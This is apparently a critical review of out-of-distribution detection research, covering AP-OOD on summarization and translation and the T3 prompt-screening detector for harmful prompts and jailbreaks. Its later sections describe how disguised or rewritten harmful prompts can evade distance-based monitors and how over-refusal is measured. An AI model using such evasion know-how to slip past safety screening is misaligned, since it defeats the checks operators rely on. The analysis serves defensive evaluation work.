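Almost all of the improvement over Deep SVDD, the best of the older methods, comes from the two news collections. Other publishers cover the same subjects as the BBC, so the averages overlap, but their articles may contain scattered clues such as a publisher's name or house style. That would explain why choosing tokens helps so much. However, when the researchers examined the tokens given the most weight in generated summaries, they found it hard to trace a text's unfamiliarity to one or a few tokens.

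Another result in the paper suggests that averaging did not erase the difference between in-distribution and OOD texts. With 10,000 web texts as examples of OOD data, a method that trains a classifier on averaged vectors missed 1.0% of OOD texts, while AP-OOD, trained with the same examples, missed 0.1%. The averages must therefore have contained most of the necessary information, and the ordinary distances gave too little weight to the directions that held it. AP-OOD's advantage may come partly from learning better directions, not only from choosing tokens.

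Attention still matters within the method, as the miss rate was 58.6% with β = 0 and 4.0% with β = 0.25. But this comparison overstates the benefit, because the β = 0 version did much worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. That is probably because the training objective handles each direction separately, so nothing makes the directions cover the whole space. The miss rate also rose from 4.0% to 18.2% between β = 0.25 and β = 2, so the choice of β matters more than the paper's description, "relatively insensitive", suggests. The team chose the settings using the web texts as OOD examples, even for the version they call unsupervised.

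The translation experiments used a smaller model trained on the English–French data of WMT15, a 2015 translation competition. The best older method was perplexity, which uses the probability the model assigns to its own translation. Entropy, the other baseline in the table, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. AP-OOD used the decoder's vectors.

| OOD text | Perplexity | Entropy | AP-OOD |
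|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 44.9% | 68.7% | 26.4% |
| Subtitles | 51.3% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
| Medical | 70.5% | 90.2% | 62.3% |
| Koran | 91.7% | 55.0% | 80.5% |
| News discussions, development set | 85.1% | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| News discussions, test set | 85.7% | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| Law | 90.8% | 93.8% | 88.2% |
| News, 2014 | 96.7% | 85.4% | 94.2% |
| Average | 77.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |

AP-OOD has the best average but does worse than entropy on four of the eight sets. On the 2014 news, it does no better than flagging texts at random, which would miss 95%.

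According to the paper, perplexity is a stronger competitor in translation than in summarization because a sentence usually has few good translations, so low probabilities suggest that the model handles the input poorly. A news article has many good summaries, and the model spreads its probability over them even when the article is similar to its training data.

AP-OOD probably misses much more in translation than in summarisation because of the ID data. XSUM comes from one broadcaster and has a consistent style, while the WMT15 training data mixes several kinds of text, including parliamentary debates, news commentary and web pages. News and legal texts differ so little from that mixture that changing how tokens are weighted can't do much to separate them.

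A third test fits this explanation. It used Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a very broad collection of text. With the Pile as ID, AP-OOD missed 55.8% of OOD texts on average, compared with 59.3% for perplexity and 89.6% for k-NN. AP-OOD detected nearly all tweets but missed 91.5% of companies' annual reports. Current language models are trained on even broader data, so "unlike anything in the training data" may be a poor definition of OOD for them. A bank could still use such a model's embeddings with its own customers' questions as the ID data, which would be a narrow collection like XSUM.

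The detector adds little time if it uses the encoder's vectors. For a batch of 32 texts, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance and 28 milliseconds for the encoder. Generating the summaries took 35 seconds, so rejecting a batch before that step saves far more time than the detector takes.

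## Screening prompts sent to language models

A company that runs a chatbot can screen each prompt before its language model answers. Most screening tools are classifiers trained on examples of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that such classifiers get worse when new jailbreaks differ from the ones they were trained on. A company can instead collect only safe prompts, treat them as in-distribution, and flag any prompt far from them. This method needs no examples of harmful prompts, so it should catch new kinds of attack as easily as old ones.

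The approach assumes that harmful prompts are unusual. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks have to depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. Some do, such as those with strings of random characters. But someone can ask how to poison a neighbour's dog in a short, ordinary sentence, and a harmless request to translate a knitting pattern into Latin may resemble nothing in the safe collection.

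### How Trust The Typical works

Trust The Typical, or T3, adapts an image detector from *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) to text.

1. Collect safe prompts (40,000 in the main tests) and split them in half. One half is the reference set, and the other stands in for incoming prompts.
2. Encode every prompt with three text encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, and scale each vector to length one.
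3. For each encoder, compute four measures of where an incoming prompt lies relative to the reference set. This gives 12 numbers per prompt.
4. Fit a density model to the 12 numbers of the safe prompts. One version of T3 uses a Gaussian mixture, and the other uses a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of the data.
5. Compute the same 12 numbers for new prompts, and flag those that the density model finds improbable.

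The first two measures use a ball around each reference prompt, with a radius equal to the distance from that prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Precision is 1 if the incoming prompt is inside any of these balls and 0 otherwise. Density is the number of balls that contain the incoming prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.

The other two use a ball around the incoming prompt, which reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other incoming prompts. Recall is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and coverage is 1 if there is at least one. (Precision and recall have different meanings here from the ones used earlier for flags.)

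Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, k is 1, the reference prompts are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the incoming prompts are at 1.4, 2.6, 8 and 8.5.

| Incoming prompt | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, if 8.5 is not in the batch | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Without the prompt at 8.5, the nearest incoming neighbour of the unusual prompt at 8 is at 2.6. The ball around 8 then has a radius of 5.4 and contains the reference prompt at 3, so the unusual prompt gets the same coverage as an ordinary one.

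### Scoring a single prompt

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch. They are undefined for a prompt that arrives alone, because there is no other incoming prompt to set the size of the ball. In the image paper, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that these two measures make the method a two-sample test, which compares one group of inputs with another. They expect no trouble in practice, since incoming data is usually a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. ICICLE's example code for the image version passes whole lists of images to the detector. When Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into software that serves language models, they checked partly written replies in batches of 32. This added at most 6% to the running time, but they did not report how well the detector worked in that setting.

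A company could score a lone prompt by adding stored safe prompts to its batch, but recall and coverage would be useless. Wherever the new prompt lay, its distances to the stored prompts and to the reference prompts would come from the same distribution, so its ball would contain the same number of reference prompts, on average, whether the prompt was harmful or safe. The two measures help only if other unusual prompts arrive at the same time, as with 8 and 8.5.

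The benchmarks meet this condition because each one mixes safe prompts with up to 10,000 harmful texts from a single collection. In a chatbot's traffic, attacks may be rare and unrelated to each other, and when they are rare, most flags may be false alarms. An experiment with subsets of the measures shows how much this could matter. The ranges cover four test sets.

| Measures used | AUROC | FPR95 |
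|---|---|---|
| All four | 99.7% to 99.98% | 0.1% to 1.6% |
| Recall and coverage | 98.5% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| Precision and density | 94.9% to 96.7% | 20.8% to 34.9% |

The last row is the best guide to how T3 would handle a single prompt, but it may overstate T3's performance. One of the four test sets is RealToxicityPrompts, on which the full method had an FPR95 of at least 16.7% in the main results, so this experiment must have used an easier set-up.

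### The main results

The paper describes its FPR95 values as false-alarm rates, but they are almost certainly the share of harmful texts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, has 520 prompts according to *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), and every method's FPR95 on it is a whole number of 520ths. The two versions of T3, for example, have values of 15.77% (82/520) and 17.31% (90/520). If these are miss rates, the paper's headline claim, a reduction in false positives of up to 40 times, would refer to missed harmful texts.

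The next table compares the one-class SVM version of T3 with plain k-NN and with DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples.

| Harmful texts | T3, AUROC | T3, share missed | k-NN, AUROC | DuoGuard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (tweets) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 80.3% | 82.7% |
| Davidson (tweets) | 99.1% | 3.5% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| CivilComments (comments on news sites) | 96.8% | 17.2% | 80.0% | 87.9% |
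| AdvBench | 95.8% | 17.3% | 42.5% | 82.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% | 67.2% | 68.2% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 58.5% | 56.0% | 80.1% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 75.9% | 68.0% | 37.9% | 77.5% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% | 22.1% | 85.3% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% | 45.0% | 84.2% |

T3 is far ahead on social media posts but far behind DuoGuard on BeaverTails and XSTest, which consist of plainly worded questions and requests. The Gaussian mixture version does better on these two, with AUROCs of 72.8% and 67.9%, but worse on all three sets of posts. Choosing between the versions therefore requires some idea of what the harmful prompts will look like.

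On BeaverTails, the k-NN detector had an AUROC of only 22.1%, meaning that it usually scored harmful questions as closer to its reference data than held-out safe prompts. This contradicts the assumption that harmful prompts are unusual. Short questions in everyday English probably have many near neighbours in a large collection of instructions, while the safe prompts include long and specialised ones.

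The gap between T3 and k-NN overstates the benefit of the new measures, because k-NN scores each prompt by itself, while T3 also uses the rest of the batch. Ganguly and colleagues also adapted nine older methods, most of them from image detection, and these usually missed more than 90% of the harmful texts. Several of them need the outputs of a trained classifier, so the team trained a small one to tell safe prompts from synthetic background text. The poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well the original methods work. The team's version of CIDER leaves out the contrastive training and keeps only a nearest-neighbour score.

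The scoring method also made some guard models look worse than they are. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, normally returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". With so few distinct scores, a threshold that accepts 95% of safe prompts may have to accept everything, which gives an FPR95 of 100%. When the team used the model's underlying probabilities instead, Llama Guard missed 36.0% of HarmBench, compared with 58.5% for T3.

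### Larger encoders made T3 worse

Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters to check that a small encoder hadn't limited the older methods' performance. The table gives averages over the six toxicity benchmarks.

| Encoder | CIDER-style k-NN, AUROC | T3 (SVM), AUROC | T3 (SVM), share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 74.8% | 97.9% | 10.4% |
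| 4 billion parameters | 72.7% | 90.2% | 34.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 75.5% | 92.2% | 31.1% |

The paper concludes that T3's lead comes from its method rather than the encoder, and T3 does stay well ahead. But T3 also missed about three times as many harmful texts as before, which the paper doesn't explain. This may be because a single large encoder replaced the three smaller ones, in which case the extra misses would show that combining encoders helps. If T3 still used three encoders, it is more sensitive to the choice of encoder than the paper suggests.

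### Harm or a different source?

In the main tests, the safe texts are held-out instructions from the collections that T3 was fitted on, and the harmful texts come from other datasets. Some of these contain tweets and news comments, which differ from instructions in domain, and pretrained embeddings detect domain shifts very well whether or not the text is harmful. T3 could therefore reach a high AUROC on OffensEval just by recognising tweets.

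The same problem affects classifiers. *When Benchmarks Lie* lists many datasets that are entirely malicious, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and others that are entirely benign. A classifier trained on a mixture of them can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack.

T3's scores on specialised subjects have the same weakness. It had AUROCs of 99.5% on harmful prompts about code and 99.8% on those about human resources, but the safe prompts were again general instructions. A detector that flagged every question about human resources would do equally well. On WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled either harmful or adversarial. This included harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so a detector could raise its score by flagging unusual wording.

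Detection also depends on the composition of the safe set. In a demonstration where the safe texts were 10,000 instructions from a single collection, Alpaca, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from toxic texts with an AUROC of 94.4%. In the main tests, where the safe texts came from a mixture of collections, the AUROC was only 62% to 73% on the toxicity benchmarks. A uniform safe set makes all other text look unusual, as a set of newsgroup posts did in earlier experiments.

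A simple check would be to score the harmless tweets in OffensEval. If T3 flagged them about as often as the offensive ones, it would be detecting tweets in general rather than offensive content.

In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) ran a more controlled test on a model's replies instead of users' prompts. Each reply's score was its cosine similarity to the average embedding of safe replies. In two datasets labelled by people, the safe and unsafe replies answered the same prompts, so differences in subject could not separate them. AUROC on these datasets was between 45.7% and 54.5% across four encoders. On a third dataset, labelled by a jury of language models, it was between 35.8% and 40.5%, so unsafe replies were usually closer to the safe average than safe replies were.

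Unsafe replies can be more similar to the average safe reply than safe replies themselves are. Suppose all embeddings have length one, with an average of (0.6, 0.1) for safe replies and (0.8, −0.1) for unsafe ones. The safe average is shorter because safe replies vary more. The average cosine similarity to the safe average is then 0.61 for safe replies and 0.77 for unsafe ones. Safe examples alone are not enough to detect this, because it depends on where the unsafe replies lie.

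When Kadadekar scored the same embeddings along the line from the unsafe average to the safe one, AUROC rose to 58.8–73.8% on the first two datasets and 75.4–79.3% on the third. Most of the improvement could be achieved with 80 to 634 labelled unsafe replies. The result applies to similarity to a single average, so it doesn't show that T3's neighbourhood measures fail in the same way, but it suggests that a modest number of harmful examples can be worth collecting.

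*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) also uses harmful examples, both to train its encoder and to place the prototypes from which it measures distance. Its method had an AUROC of 98.6% on WildGuardMix, compared with 88.8% for T3. However, the encoder was trained on the same kind of data, so this result doesn't show how well the method would catch new attacks.

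### Over-refusal and other languages

Over-refusal means rejecting harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. OR-Bench tests for this with both prompts of this kind and toxic ones. T3's SVM version had an AUROC of 93.4% on OR-Bench, about the same as DuoGuard's 93.1%. Since the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, this result is better evidence than the results on tweets that T3 can recognise harm.

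Ganguly and colleagues' test on OR-Bench is weak evidence about over-refusal because they fitted a separate detector for it, using 3,500 of the benchmark's harmless prompts as the safe set. The safe set therefore already included alarming but harmless wording. The test doesn't show how the general detector, fitted on ordinary instructions, would classify such prompts.

The paper's claim that T3 reduces over-refusals by 75% also seems to rest on the confusion over FPR95. The Gaussian mixture version's FPR95 of 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones, so this version missed 22% of the toxic prompts, compared with 15% for Llama Guard. The thresholds were set to accept 95% of the safe prompts, which fixes over-refusal at about 5%, so the comparison can't show that T3 refuses fewer safe prompts.

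Trained classifiers can have severe over-refusal even when their standard test results are excellent. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Detectors that were almost perfect on familiar data still blocked many legitimate questions about security. These questions scored so high that no threshold could separate them from attacks. Adding harmless but difficult examples to the training data solved the problem for questions from the curated collection but largely failed for those from outside sources.

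On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, the SVM version of T3 had an AUROC between 97.7% and 98.2% in every language. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this consistency to a pattern of harm that is the same in all languages. But the only safe prompts they describe are 30,000 from the OpenAssistant collection, with no separate set for each language. If the detector flagged all Hindi text, its AUROC for Hindi would be high. The test would need harmless Hindi prompts to rule this out.

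One variant gives a further hint that T3 relies on differences between sources. Before encoding each prompt, the team added a safety analysis written by a language model, which should have made harm easier to recognise. On the English part of RTP-LX, the SVM version's AUROC instead fell from 98.0% to 79.1%. The paper's explanation is that the model often wrote its analysis in the prompt's language, but this can't account for the drop in English. The added text may have made prompts from different sources look more alike. The evidence is mixed, though, because the same change improved the Gaussian mixture version's results in the other languages.

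### Prompts that resemble safe text

One general limit of distance-based detection is that an attacker can make a harmful prompt resemble safe ones.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested its detector on 11 unseen sources of attacks. The farther a source was from the nearest known source, the more often the detector caught it, with a correlation of 0.98. Part of this correlation is built in, because the paper calculates both the distance and the detection decision from the same scores. But the result confirms that novelty alone doesn't make an attack easy to detect.

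Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 46 prompts from HILL, which rewrites harmful requests as innocent-sounding study questions. The Gaussian mixture version had an AUROC of 98.0% and missed two of the prompts. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the prompts all share one style, which may have made them easy to separate from the 250 safe prompts, all from the Dolly collection. The test had no separate set of real students' questions, so it is unclear whether T3 was responding to the hidden request or to the way it was phrased.

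The choice of layer may also affect how well a disguised prompt evades detection. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tracked the nearest neighbours of disguised prompts through a language model's layers. The disguised prompts were closer to openly harmful prompts in early layers and moved towards harmless ones in later layers. Comparing several layers could therefore catch disguised prompts that a detector using only the final embedding would miss.

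It is also hard to know whether a test attack is new to a detector. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) deals with this by training its own detectors on data that excludes the seven kinds of failure it tests. The pretraining data of the underlying language models may still have included similar text.

### Harmful text in the safe set

The other general limit is contamination of the reference set. T3's precision measure is especially sensitive to it, because an isolated prompt has a large ball. If the earlier example also had a harmful reference prompt at 9, its nearest reference neighbour would be at 3, so its ball would stretch from 3 to 15. The incoming prompt at 8 would then have a precision of 1, the same as an ordinary prompt. Its density would be 1/5, still only half that of the prompt at 1.4.

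Ganguly and colleagues found that T3 fails when the safe set is heavily contaminated. They used hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset of paired replies, one preferred by human raters and one rejected. When they treated the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, no method did significantly better than chance. They attribute this to the large amount of toxic text in the preferred replies, such as lists of profanities. But the two replies in a pair are also nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.95, so a clean reference set might not have been enough.

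The body of the paper describes a safe set drawn from three collections of instructions, with no harmful or toxic examples, but the appendix lists a fourth source, hh-rlhf, which supplied a quarter of the 40,000 texts. This may help explain the poor results on BeaverTails, many of whose questions come from Anthropic's tests of how models respond to harmful requests. If hh-rlhf added similar questions to the safe set, the harmful questions in BeaverTails would have looked in-distribution. Refitting T3 without hh-rlhf and retesting it on BeaverTails would show how much of the failure comes from contamination.
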